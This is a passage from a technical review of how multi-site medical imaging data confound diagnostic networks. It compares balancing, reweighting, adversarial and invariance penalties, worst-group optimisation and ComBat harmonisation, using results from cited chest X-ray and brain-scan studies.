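Compton and colleagues offer some evidence for this explanation. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the hospital was also hardest to predict from the atelectasis networks' representations (93% accuracy, compared with 99% for the other labels). But they compare only one label with the rest. Of the seven specific findings, atelectasis also has the smallest prevalence ratio between the four collections, so balancing had less to correct.

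### Clues that balancing leaves in place

Schrouff and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to test several ways balancing can fail. A network had to classify each digit as above or below 5, and red or blue noise at the top of the image served as the irrelevant clue.

In the simplest version, colour was strongly related to the label in the training data but otherwise unconnected to it. Balancing raised the network's worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84% on test images where colour and label were unrelated. After balancing, the researchers could also no longer predict colour from the network's representation better than by guessing. Balancing can therefore remove both the encoding of a confounder and the network's reliance on it, at least when a small network learns a simple task and nothing else in the image complicates it.

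In a further experiment, a green cross was added in the left or right corner of the images. Its position was related to both the label and the colour, but the data were balanced only for colour. On unconfounded images, worst-group accuracy was 56% and overall accuracy was 65%. In pooled hospital data, a scanner model or age group that developers did not consider when they balanced the sites could have the same effect as the cross.

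The most severe failure occurred when the colour of the noise depended on both the label and a hidden nuisance factor. The noise was blue if the digit belonged to class 1 or the hidden factor was present, and red otherwise. Even when balancing makes all four combinations of class and hidden factor equally common, every red image belongs to class 0 and two thirds of the blue ones belong to class 1, so colour remains a good predictor. The network's accuracy was 90% on the balanced training distribution, but its worst-group accuracy was zero on test images where colour was unrelated to the digit.

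Portable scans could cause a similar problem. Hospital A might use a portable machine for every patient, while hospital B uses one only for patients too ill to leave the ward. Even if prevalence were equal at both hospitals, the marks of a portable scan would still predict disease, because at B only very ill patients have them. A network that learned this would give false alarms at a new hospital that uses portable machines for convenience.

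Schrouff and colleagues also give conditions under which balancing is enough. For hospitals, the conditions are that the signs of disease look the same at every site among patients with the same label, and that everything else in the image depends only on the site. Balancing can work without these conditions, but real hospitals often violate them. For example, one hospital's pneumonia patients may be sicker than another's, so their lungs look worse even though both groups have the same label.

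Differences in labelling violate the same conditions, because developers balance the share of images labelled diseased rather than the share of patients who have the disease. Suppose 20% of the images at both hospitals carry the pneumonia label. At B, all of these show the disease, but A's software also labels hedged reports as positive, and half of its positives have healthy-looking lungs. Among healthy-looking images, 11% then carry the label at A and none do at B. Although the label is equally common at both hospitals, knowing the hospital still helps predict it in the images that show no disease.

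The results on photographs were mixed. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures, blond hair is much more common among women than men. Balancing the training data raised a hair-colour network's worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67%, still below its overall accuracy of 84% on the balanced test. The researchers suspect that some other attribute explains the remaining gap, but they found no single one with a strong correlation in the balanced data.

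They also warn against adding a penalty for dependence on the nuisance without first considering how the data arose. Such a penalty markedly improved worst-group accuracy with the mixed clue but lowered it to chance with the green cross, probably because the network came to rely on the cross alone.

### When weights lose their effect

Reweighting may also have little effect on a large network. Weights matter only when there is a trade-off, where reducing the loss on some images increases it on others. A model with few parameters can't fit every image, so it fits those with large weights more closely. A large network may be able to fit them all, which leaves few such trade-offs.

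Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but this effect disappeared after many passes through the data. Networks with 17 different weightings then agreed on test images about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting values (82% and 78%, respectively).

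This result is easiest to explain for a linear classifier. Once the classifier separates the training classes perfectly, further training with cross-entropy moves its boundary towards the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest images on either side. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving an image a weight of 5 is like including it five times, and that extra copies of a point don't move this boundary. The same argument applies to equal batches, which repeat the images from small groups. Undersampling can move the boundary, because it can remove the points that fix it, and it had a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

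Their weights applied to classes. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) instead weighted each combination of label and irrelevant attribute in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, which is closer to balancing by site and class. In CelebA, where they predicted hair colour, blond men are the smallest group, at about 1% of the images. In the example above, the 200 diseased images from B are also 1% of the pooled data.

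With reweighting, Sagawa and colleagues' smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. As they made the network wider, its average error fell and it came to classify every training image correctly, but its worst-group error rose above 60%. They argue that a large network can more easily fit the training images by using the irrelevant attribute for most of them and memorising the few exceptions than by learning a noisier feature that works for all of them. In the hospital example, such a network could classify images from B as healthy unless they showed very obvious disease, and memorise the 200 training images that break this rule. It would then miss less obvious disease in new patients at B.

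Undersampling reversed the pattern. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, keeping only 3.4% of the CelebA images, and a large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error, 11.1%, was about the same as that of the small reweighted network trained on all the data. This method discards more images than Compton and colleagues' did. In the example, it would leave 800 images, 200 in each of the four groups, instead of 11,000. It is doubtful that a diagnostic network could learn to detect a subtle disease from so few images, since that is a much harder task than classifying hair colour.

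Weights can regain their effect in several ways. Byrd and Lipton restored some of it by penalizing large parameters, but the strength of the penalty then determines how much the weights matter, so the right setting is hard to choose. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which falls exponentially as a correct prediction becomes more confident. They replaced it with a loss that falls more slowly, and reweighting worked even in networks that fitted every training image. Test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with reweighted cross-entropy. Undersampling with ordinary cross-entropy was also highly competitive in their experiments.

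The simplest solution is to stop training before the effect of re-weighting fades. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyses a simplified network that learns a distinction in time inversely proportional to how strongly it features in the training labels. If common classes have *R* times as many images as rare ones, the network learns to tell the common classes apart about √*R* times sooner than the rare ones, or about three times sooner when *R* = 10. With suitable weights, it learns both distinctions at the same time, although the weighted and unweighted networks eventually reach the same solution.

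The same order appeared in an experiment on handwritten digits, with 100 images in each of two classes and 10 in each of two others. Without weighting, the network separated the common classes by step 40 and the rare ones only by step 183. With weighting, all the classes had improved together by step 70. This supports early stopping as a reply to Byrd and Lipton, but the experiment is tiny, and the analysis concerns rare classes rather than the relationship between class and site.

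The problem may be less serious for chest radiographs than the cat and dog results suggest. Compton and colleagues trained for at most 20,000 batches of 128 images, about 13 passes through the MIMIC-CXR training images, and performance usually stopped improving well before that. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the effect of the weights could take 100 passes or more to disappear. Developers who reweight by site would still need to decide when to stop training based on a measure that accounts for the groups, such as worst-group accuracy, because a pooled AUC could keep rising while the network memorises the diseased images from the low-prevalence site.

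### Departments and other labels

Developers can balance prevalence only across the sites they have recorded. Suppose half of hospital A's 10,000 images come from a ward with a prevalence of 35% and half from a clinic with a prevalence of 5%, which gives 20% overall. Undersampling hospital B doesn't change A's images, so the odds of disease are still about ten times as high on the ward as in the clinic. Reweighting by hospital doesn't help either, because it gives diseased images from both departments the same weight. If the departments use different scanners, the network can still use the scanner to help predict disease. Compton and colleagues note that the confounding they describe could arise this way within one hospital.

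Treating each department as a separate site would solve this but would also divide the data into smaller groups. In the example, B has only 200 diseased images. Splitting them among four departments and two types of scanner would leave an average of 25 per group, and some groups would probably have none.

Balancing one diagnosis also leaves the others almost unchanged. Pneumonia is about twice as prevalent in PadChest as in CheXpert, so a developer would discard roughly half of CheXpert's images without pneumonia to match the two datasets. Effusion would still be present in 39–42% of the remaining CheXpert images, however much the two diagnoses overlap, and in 6% of PadChest images. A network that learns both diagnoses at once, as Zech and colleagues' network did with nine, would still benefit from recognising the hospital. Balancing all the diagnoses together is difficult because seven findings,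 each present or absent, have 128 possible combinations, which makes 512 groups across four hospitals. Compton and colleagues tested only networks trained on a single diagnosis and acknowledge that networks trained on several might behave differently.

### Sites with only one class

When a site supplies only diseased or only healthy images, as in complete confounding, balancing can equalise prevalence only by removing that site. Many collections include both such sites and sites that supply both classes.

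Hahn, Mackey and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting alcohol dependence from multi‐site brain structural measures*, used brain scans of 2,034 people from 27 sites. They analysed 150 measurements from each scan, such as the thickness of a region of the cortex, instead of the images. Of the 24 sites used for training, five had both patients and controls, three had only patients and 16 had only controls. They used the other three sites as an external test.

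The researchers estimated performance in two ways. First, they split the participants at random, so the same sites appeared in training and testing. Second, they held out each of the five mixed sites in turn for testing and averaged the five within-site AUCs. The table gives the AUCs for logistic regression. The other classifiers they tried gave similar results on the training sites.

| Training sites | Random split | Leaving out one mixed site | Three new sites |
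|---|---|---|---|
| Five mixed | 0.723 | 0.644 | 0.717 |
| Five mixed, three with only patients | 0.907 | 0.560 | 0.647 |
| All 24 | 0.917 | 0.636 | 0.697 |

Adding the three patient-only sites raised the AUC by 0.18 on the random split but lowered it by 0.08 on the left-out sites. The standard deviation across the five mixed sites was 0.13–0.19, so the 0.08 drop is uncertain by itself, but the three training sets rank in the same order on the external test. The classifier seems to have learned to recognise the patient-only sites, which helped only when those sites also appeared in the test data.

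Adding the 16 control-only sites recovered most of the loss. Hahn and colleagues suggest that the additional participants and better overall balance helped, and that the wider variety of scanners made it harder for the classifier to use any one scanner as a sign of alcohol dependence. Even so, the classifier had the highest AUC on both tests at unfamiliar sites when it was trained on the five mixed sites alone, without the 19 one-class sites.

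Hahn and colleagues had more success by limiting the classifier to a few measurements. They searched for measurements that predicted alcohol dependence at mixed sites left out of training, and kept four: the thickness of two regions of the cortex, the surface area of a third and the volume of the left putamen, a structure deep in the brain. A classifier trained on all 24 sites with only these four measurements had an AUC of 0.768 at the three new sites, compared with 0.697 for the classifier that used all 150. Keeping three measurements would have given an AUC of 0.782, and keeping five would have given 0.737.

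## Training methods that penalise dependence on site

Balancing changes the training data so that the site no longer predicts the label. Developers can also add a penalty to the loss that grows when the network's representation or score depends on the site. The penalty is meant to prevent scores from varying with the site, which can still happen when a network is trained on balanced data.

### How adversarial training works

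An adversarially trained network has three parts. The encoder converts an image into a representation, **z**. The disease head calculates the probability of disease from **z**, and the site head calculates the probability of each site from the same **z**. Each head has its own cross-entropy loss, L(disease) or L(site), and each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder converts a batch of images into representations, and both heads make their predictions.
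2. The disease head's parameters change slightly in the direction that lowers L(disease).
3. The site head's parameters change in the direction that lowers L(site), so this head gets better at recognising the hospital.
4. The encoder's parameters change in the direction that lowers L(disease) − λ·L(site). Because of the minus sign, the disease becomes easier to predict from **z** and the hospital becomes harder.

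Developers choose λ, the weight given to hiding the site relative to predicting the disease. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the site head lets software carry out all the updates together. It passes **z** to the site head unchanged but reverses the sign of the training signal that comes back. The encoder is therefore adjusted in the direction opposite to what would help the site head.

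Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, explain why this should work. If the site head is always the best possible predictor of site, the encoder can raise L(site) only by removing information about the site from **z**. In symbols, the best site head has a loss of H(*s*) − I(*s*; **z**). H(*s*) is the uncertainty about the site before seeing the image, and I(*s*; **z**), the mutual information, is the amount by which **z** reduces it. Since H(*s*) does not depend on the network, the encoder in effect minimises

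L(disease) + λ·I(*s*; **z**).

With two sites of equal size, L(site) is near 0 when the site is easy to identify and rises to log 2, or about 0.693, when the site head does no better than chance.

Leming, Das and Im (2023) trained an adversarial network on 17,076 routine clinical brain scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. They report in *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI* that the network removed the major demographic and technical confounders.

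### Why sites should not all have the same scores

If the site head does no better than chance, **z** has the same distribution at every site, and so do the disease scores. Researchers call this marginal invariance because it does not condition on the label. It does no harm when disease prevalence is the same at every site, but it makes errors unavoidable when prevalence differs.

Suppose a classifier calls the same share *q* of images positive at two sites, whose prevalences are π_A and π_B. At site A, *q* equals the prevalence minus the missed cases plus the false alarms, all as shares of the site's images. The error rate is the missed cases plus the false alarms, so it must be at least |π_A − *q*|. The same holds at site B, and adding the two gives

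error at A + error at B ≥ |π_A − *q*| + |π_B − *q*| ≥ |π_A − π_B|.

For pneumonia at Mount Sinai and the NIH, a marginally invariant classifier's error rates at the two sites must add up to at least 0.342 − 0.012 = 0.33. If it made no mistakes at Mount Sinai, it would also call 34.2% of the NIH images positive, and at least 96% of those would be false positives. A classifier that calls every image healthy has error rates that add up to 0.354, so even the best marginally invariant classifier hardly improves on it by this measure.

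Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, cite a more general inequality with the same implication, but it is looser and gives a minimum below 0.1 for these two hospitals. They also prove that when prevalence differs, a representation normally cannot have the same distribution across sites both overall and within each class. The overall distribution at a site is a mixture of its diseased and healthy images. If each class has the same distribution at both sites but the proportions differ, the mixtures differ too, unless diseased and healthy images have the same distribution as each other. In that case the representation is useless for diagnosis.

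Marginal invariance can even make a network rely on the site. A network that recognises pneumonia equally well at both hospitals gives high scores more often at Mount Sinai, because more patients there have pneumonia. To even out the scores, the encoder must either discard information about pneumonia or identify each image's site and compensate, for instance by raising the scores of NIH images. If it compensates, the same patient would get a different score at the other hospital, even though the site head may be unable to predict the site from **z**.

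The conflict is greatest when the confounder completely determines the label. *Genopathomic profiling identifies signatures for immunotherapy response of lung adenocarcinoma* describes a network that predicts a tumour's mutation count from small patches of a slide. The researchers could easily identify the slide from the network's final layer, so they added a gradient reversal layer to make this harder. But each slide has only one mutation count, so hiding the slide's identity completely would also remove the information needed to predict the count. Any benefit must therefore come from hiding the identity only partly.

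### Independence given the label

A better requirement is that diseased images have the same distribution of scores at every site, and that healthy images do too. This is called conditional invariance, or independence of site given the label. Developers can enforce it by giving the site head the label along with **z**, or by applying the penalty separately to diseased and healthy images.

Conditional invariance allows the share of images called positive to differ between sites. If a classifier detects 80% of pneumonia cases and correctly calls 90% of healthy patients negative at both hospitals, it calls 34% of images positive at Mount Sinai and 11% at the NIH, because pneumonia is more common in the Mount Sinai images.

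Makar and D'Amour (2022) prove in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* that a conditionally invariant classifier keeps the same average loss when the link between group (here, site) and disease changes. The average loss in a test set is a weighted average of the losses for the four combinations of site and label. If the loss on diseased images is the same at both sites, and so is the loss on healthy images, the average does not depend on which site supplies more of either. For the same reason, the classifier's AUC does not depend on the mix of sites. A gap between a classifier's AUCs on two test sets that differ only in this mix is therefore a sign that the classifier still depends on site.

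The proof assumes that disease and site both shape the image, that neither causes the other, and that their association comes from sampling, that is, from which patients each hospital images. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, call this structure anti-causal, because the model predicts a cause (the disease) from its effect (the image). Their example is a program that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand, where lighting, camera wear and the use of eye drops varied.

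Wang and Veitch show that other causal structures require other kinds of invariance. Marginal invariance can be correct when the model predicts an outcome that does not affect the input, such as whether readers will find a product review helpful. They warn that enforcing the wrong kind of invariance may increase a model's dependence on the irrelevant factors.

Pooled hospital data fit these assumptions only roughly, because labelling rules and the severity of disease differ between hospitals. Suppose 60% of one hospital's pneumonia cases are severe and 20% of another's, and a network detects 95% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones at either hospital. It will detect 77% of cases at the first hospital and 59% at the second. A conditional penalty treats this gap as dependence on site, although the network does not use the site. To close the gap, the network would have to get worse at detecting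 severe cases or start using the site to compensate.

Makar and D'Amour also assume that disease looks much the same in every group. They consider this plausible for pneumonia in men and women but not for heart conditions in children and adults, whose electrocardiograms differ greatly. They require every combination of group and label to appear in the training data, so their method does not cover complete confounding.

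### Training the adversary on one class

Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, applied conditional invariance to one class only. They trained a network to detect HIV infection from the brain scans of 122 patients and 223 healthy controls. The patients were older on average (51 compared with 45), so age was a confounder. The adversarial head learned to predict age from the controls' representations only, so that the network would ignore normal ageing but still use any faster ageing due to HIV.

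Zhao and colleagues then compared this network with an ordinary one on patients and controls of matching ages. Balanced accuracy was 74.2% for the adversarial network and 68.4% for the ordinary one. The adversarial network detected 62.7% of the younger patients, and the ordinary one detected 36.3%. They also trained a new head to predict age from each network's finished representation. Among controls, the correlation between predicted and true age was 0.12 for the adversarial network and 0.95 for the ordinary one.

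In another experiment, accuracy depended on which class was used to train the adversary. The networks classified 674 adolescents as boys or girls from brain scans, with pubertal development as the confounder. On a matched subset of 400, the ordinary network's balanced accuracy was 87.3%. Training the adversary only on boys gave 88.5%, only on girls 84.3%, and on everyone, regardless of label, 83.3%. The low figure for everyone is expected, because training that ignores the label aims for marginal invariance. But the method gives no clear reason to prefer boys to girls, so a developer would have to try both. An adversary trained on only one class also leaves the network's features for the other class free to depend on the confounder.

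### Weighting the data before applying the penalty

Another way to repair marginal invariance is to weight the data first so that every site has the same prevalence. The same distribution of scores at every site is then a reasonable requirement. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, combine the usual balancing weights with a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Their method minimises

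Σᵢ *u*ᵢ ℓᵢ + α·MMD²(representations at site 0, representations at site 1),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on image *i*, *u*ᵢ is its weight, and α plays the role of λ. The MMD also uses the weights. To calculate its square, one takes the average similarity between pairs of representations from site 0, adds the average for pairs from site 1, and subtracts twice the average for pairs with one from each. With a suitable measure of similarity, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. No site head is needed, so nothing has to be trained against the encoder.

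For a simple model whose score is **w** · **x**, Makar and colleagues prove that the penalty directly limits reliance on site. If **Δ** is the average difference between the two groups' images in the balanced data and the discrepancy is at most τ, then |**w** · **Δ**|, the amount by which that difference shifts the score, is also at most τ.

They tested the method on CheXpert radiographs, with sex instead of site as the confounder. In the training data, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. The table gives each network's AUC on test data with the same pattern and on test data in which sex and pneumonia were unrelated.

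| Training | Same pattern | Sex unrelated to pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Penalty given the label, no weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combination was the most accurate when sex no longer predicted pneumonia, and weights alone did less well. But the combined method still used sex to some extent, because its AUC fell by 0.10 between the two columns, and a conditionally invariant network would have the same AUC in both. The penalty given the label had the smallest drop, 0.02, but its results varied a lot between runs. Makar and colleagues suspect that this penalty is hard to estimate from small batches, because it needs enough images of each class from each group. In the hospital data, a batch of 128 NIH images would contain only one or two with pneumonia.

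The ordinary network is a weak baseline here. Overall prevalence was 30%, so a rule based only on sex would have an AUC of about 0.86 on the data with the same pattern. The ordinary network reached only 0.71, although using sex would have lowered its training loss, so it may have been poorly trained.

### Nuisance-randomised distillation

Puli and colleagues' method, nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD), also starts by balancing the data. In the first step, nuisance randomisation, developers either reweight the images or train a generative model to produce artificial ones, so that the label and the nuisance are independent. In the second step, distillation, the network learns a representation *r* by maximising

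average log-likelihood of *y* given *r* − λ·I(*y*, *r*; *n*),

where *y* is the label and *n* the nuisance. The mutual information is zero only if the label and the representation together carry no information about the nuisance. The representation must therefore be independent of the nuisance, and knowing the nuisance must not help to predict the label once the representation is known. Balancing alone does not ensure the latter, as the example with normally distributed features showed.

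Puli and colleagues first considered penalising only how much the nuisance helps to predict the disease once *r* is known. With that penalty alone, training could get stuck on a representation that contains the nuisance and noise but no information about the disease, because adding a little of that information would raise the penalty by more than it improved the prediction. Also requiring *r* to be independent of the nuisance prevents this.

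NuRD can work without a record of the site because the nuisance can be part of the image. For chest radiographs, the nuisance was a four-pixel border around each 32 × 32 image, which shows signs of the scanner and hospital but almost no lung. A separate model predicts pneumonia from the border, and its predictions determine the weights of the training images. The diagnostic network takes the whole image as input and does not need a separate border image after training.

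Their experiment used two real hospital collections. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia images came from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert. In the test data, these shares were reversed. Half the images in each set showed pneumonia. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published accuracies, give separate results for images that fit the training pattern and images that do not, such as pneumonia images from CheXpert.

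| Training | Accuracy, same mix | Accuracy, reversed mix | Images that fit the pattern (calculated) | Images that break it (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 37% | 96% | 31% |
| NuRD, reweighted images | 75% | 61% | 77% | 59% |
| NuRD, generated images | 70% | 41% | 74% | 37% |

A rule based only on the hospital would score 90% and 10% on the two mixes, so the ordinary network relied heavily on the hospital. Reweighted NuRD relied on it much less, but its accuracy still differed by 18 percentage points between images that fit the pattern and images that broke it, which suggests that some reliance remained. If both kinds of image were equally common, its accuracy would be about 68%, compared with 63% for the ordinary network. The gain in recognising pneumonia is therefore much smaller than the rise from 37% to 61%.

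The version with generated images was 90% accurate on its own artificial data but only 41% accurate on the reversed real data. Puli and colleagues suggest that the generated images may have been too poor in quality, or may have depended too little on the border.

### Separate parts for disease and confounder

Adversarial training pushes information about the site out of the representation. Representation splitting gives it a place of its own. The encoder produces two parts, **z**₁ and **z**₂, from which separate heads predict the disease and the confounder. Training minimises

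½[L(disease) + L(confounder)] + λ·D(**z**₁, **z**₂),

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. After training, only **z**₁ contributes to the diagnosis.

Müller and Berens compared three choices of D with adversarial training and with rebalancing, in which they repeated images from the smaller groups. The three choices were distance correlation, MINE and a version of MMD. Distance correlation compares the distances between images in **z**₁ with the distances between the same images in **z**₂, and is zero only if the two parts are independent. MINE trains an extra network to estimate mutual information.

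The experiments used three confounders, none of which was a hospital. With handwritten digits, the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the confounder was line thickness. In CheXpert, the task was to detect pleural effusion, and the confounder was the patient's sex. In retinal scans, the task was to detect drusen (small deposits under the retina), and the confounder was an artificial filter that imitated scanner noise.

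In the main experiment, 95% of training images followed the association between label and confounder, for example men with effusion and women without it. About half the images had each label, so prevalence was roughly 95% in one group and 5% in the other. The balanced test had no association, and the reversed test had the opposite one. The researchers also measured how often a simple classifier, a vote among the 30 nearest images, identified the confounder from **z**₁. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

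| Training | Effusion AUC, balanced | Effusion AUC, reversed | Sex identified | Drusen AUC, reversed | Filter identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 0.92 | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
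| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |
| MINE + rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 50% | 0.97 | 54% |
| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.82 | 88% |
| MMD + rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 60% | 0.93 | 96% |

Distance correlation with rebalancing was the most consistent method. MINE did almost as well even without rebalancing, but took 52 minutes to train on the CheXpert images, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing. On the reversed digits, both methods raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.98.

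Most of the benefit on CheXpert came from rebalancing. Adding distance correlation made sex much harder to identify but raised the reversed AUC only from 0.84 to 0.85, a gain much smaller than the variation between training runs. The rebalanced network encoded sex but seems to have relied on it very little. On the retinal scans, the penalty appeared to help more, raising the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98, although the rebalanced network's results varied widely.

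Distance correlation did little for effusion without rebalancing, probably because of the same conflict that makes marginal invariance wrong. If disease and sex go together in 95% of the training images, a part of the representation that predicts disease well must be correlated with a part that predicts sex well, so penalising the correlation makes one of the predictions worse. This does not explain why MINE succeeded without rebalancing.

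MMD may have performed poorly because this version compares the distributions of **z**₁ and **z**₂, which doesn't measure how dependent they are. If the two parts were exact copies of each other, they would be completely dependent, but their distributions would be identical and the penalty would be zero. Makar and colleagues' MMD instead compares representations from two groups of patients. This explanation is simpler than the one Müller and Berens suggest, which is that MMD is sensitive to feature distributions. After rebalancing, the filter could still be identified from **z**₁ in 96% of retinal scans.

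The benchmark's 95% association is also stronger than that between most pairs of hospitals. It makes the odds of disease 361 times as high in one group as in the other, compared with 43 times for pneumonia at Mount Sinai and the NIH. In a benchmark with equal groups, a ratio of 43 corresponds to an association of about 87%. Müller and Berens found little benefit on the digits at 85% or below, and clear gains on the retinal scans only from about 90%. For effusion, however, several methods helped at 70–85%. Effusion was the hardest of the three tasks, and confounders matter most when the diagnosis is unclear from the image, so pneumonia may behave more like effusion than like the digits.

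### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Worst-group optimisation has no explicit penalty. Developers divide the training images by site and label, calculate each group's average loss, L_g, and minimise the largest one:

minimise max_g L_g.

A network that gives low scores to every NIH image has a high loss on the NIH patients with pneumonia, so training concentrates on them until another group has the highest loss. The method therefore discourages reliance on the site when this causes errors in at least one group. It does not require the score to be independent of the site. A group may also have the highest loss only because its images are blurred or its labels are wrong.

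The groups must be known and large enough to learn from. Puli and colleagues point out that with a complex nuisance, such as an image border, nearly every group would contain a single image, which would encourage the network to memorise the training data. Small groups cause the same problem to a lesser degree. Like balancing weights, the method also has little effect once a large network has fitted every training image, because every group's loss is then close to zero.

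### Weak site heads

In adversarial training, a high L(site) shows only that one particular head could not predict the site. Suppose the representation is a single number, with half of hospital A's images at −1, the other half at +1, and all of hospital B's at 0. A linear head cannot separate the hospitals, so its loss is as high as if it were guessing. But the absolute value of the number identifies the hospital every time, and a disease head with an extra layer could learn to compute it.

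Something similar may have happened in the benchmark by Müller and Berens, which used linear heads. After adversarial training, the vote among nearest images still identified sex 69% of the time and the filter 76% of the time. A site head can also be weak because it learns too slowly to keep up with changes in the encoder. Training a new head on the finished representation, as Zhao and colleagues did, guards against this, though a different type of head might still identify the site when the new one cannot.

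### Choosing λ

If the penalty's weight, λ, is too small, the penalty has little effect, and if it is too large, the network loses information about disease along with information about the site. Developers can't choose λ by measuring the loss on held-out images from the same hospitals, because using the site lowers that loss too, so the value with the lowest loss would tend to be close to zero.

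Makar and colleagues calculate the weighted MMD on held-back data and reject every model for which it differs significantly from zero. They then choose the most accurate of the remaining models. Held-back data are necessary because a network can overfit the penalty, which makes the sites look more alike in the training images than they really are. But if the held-back set is small, the significance test may miss a real difference and accept models that still depend on the site.

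### Which confounders the penalty covers

Most of these methods require developers to know which confounder to penalise and to have it recorded for every training image. Like balancing, a penalty on hospital does not cover differences between scanners or departments within a hospital. A network may also rely on another clue once training has suppressed the penalised one. Makar and colleagues developed their method for a confounder with two values. They suggest comparing every pair of values when there are more than two, but the number of pairs grows quickly. The 41 sites in the brain scans of Souza and colleagues would need 820 comparisons.

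NuRD does not need site records, but the nuisance variable it uses must contain no real evidence of disease. The border of a chest radiograph is a reasonable choice for pneumonia. Using the border leaves some dependence on site unpenalised, however, because a scanner may change how the lungs look in ways that do not show at the edge of the image.

### Hospitals outside the training data

A penalty makes the model's scores similar across the training sites, but a new hospital may differ from them in other ways. If the score is a linear function of the image representation, removing the average difference between two hospitals constrains the weights in only one direction, and removing the differences among ten hospitals constrains them in at most nine. A new scanner could shift the representation in a direction in which the training sites did not differ, and the penalty would not have constrained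 the weights in that direction.

Prevalence can also change between sites. Wang and Veitch show that in an anti-causal problem, the loss at a new site depends on the prevalence there, even with an ideal invariant representation. If a network trained at the prevalence of the NIH data were used at a hospital with Mount Sinai's prevalence, errors on diseased patients would count nearly 30 times as much in the average loss as they did in training.

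According to Wang and Veitch, no invariance method consistently beats ordinary training on benchmarks with real-world differences between training and test sources. They attribute this partly to researchers choosing a kind of invariance that does not match the causal structure of the problem. The chest X-ray experiments by Makar, Puli and Müller and their colleagues do not show whether these methods do better at new hospitals, because the training and test images came from the same collections.

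Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, point out that no classifier's performance can be guaranteed at an unseen site without further assumptions about how the sites are related. They propose assuming only that part of the relationship between features and label is the same at every site, and estimating the rest from unlabelled data at the new site. A hospital could supply such data before using a classifier. The paper tests the method on simulations and on measurements from an optical device, not on medical images.

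## Correcting features or scores site by site

Balancing and penalties both change how a network is trained, but the people who use a network can't always retrain it. The encoder may be a foundation model that another organisation trained, or researchers may have only a table of measurements from each scan. They can still correct the features or the final disease score separately for each site.

### How ComBat adjusts features

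Harmonisation is the statistical adjustment of images or features to remove differences between sites. The survey *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Yang, Shomal-Zadeh and Gholipour, 2025) separates methods that change the image itself, such as histogram matching, from methods that change only the extracted features, such as the thickness of a region of cortex. Changing features is less likely to distort anatomy and needs little computing power, but the result depends on the software that extracted them.

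ComBat, the best-known method for features, began as a way to combine batches of gene-expression data. Bayer and colleagues give its model of a feature *Y* measured in one person at site *s*:

Y = α + **x** · **β** + γₛ + δₛε.

Here α is the feature's overall mean, **x** holds covariates such as age and sex, **β** holds their effects, and ε is the remaining variation between people. The site adds a constant shift, γₛ, and stretches or shrinks the variation by a factor δₛ. ComBat estimates all of these and then computes

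Y(adjusted) = (Y − α − **x** · **β** − γₛ)/δₛ + α + **x** · **β**.

Suppose the average cortex is 2.5 mm thick, and one scanner adds 0.1 mm to measurements and increases their deviations from the average by a quarter. If the covariates have no effect, ComBat corrects a measurement of 2.85 mm from that scanner to (2.85 − 2.5 − 0.1)/1.25 + 2.5 = 2.7 mm. Estimates of the shift and scale are unreliable at a site with few people, so ComBat pulls the estimates for each feature towards their typical values across all the features at that site.

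### Harmonising sites with different prevalences

ComBat treats any difference between sites that the covariates don't explain as a site effect. When disease prevalence varies between sites, part of that difference comes from the patients. Suppose a feature equals 1 in patients with pneumonia and 0 in everyone else, and the scanners at Mount Sinai and the NIH are identical. The feature's average at each site is then the prevalence there, 0.342 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at the NIH. Centring, the simplest form of harmonisation, subtracts each site's average from the feature values of its images.

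| | Mount Sinai | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, before centring | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy, before centring | 0 | 0 |
| Amount subtracted | 0.342 | 0.012 |
| Diseased, after centring | 0.658 | 0.988 |
| Healthy, after centring | −0.342 | −0.012 |

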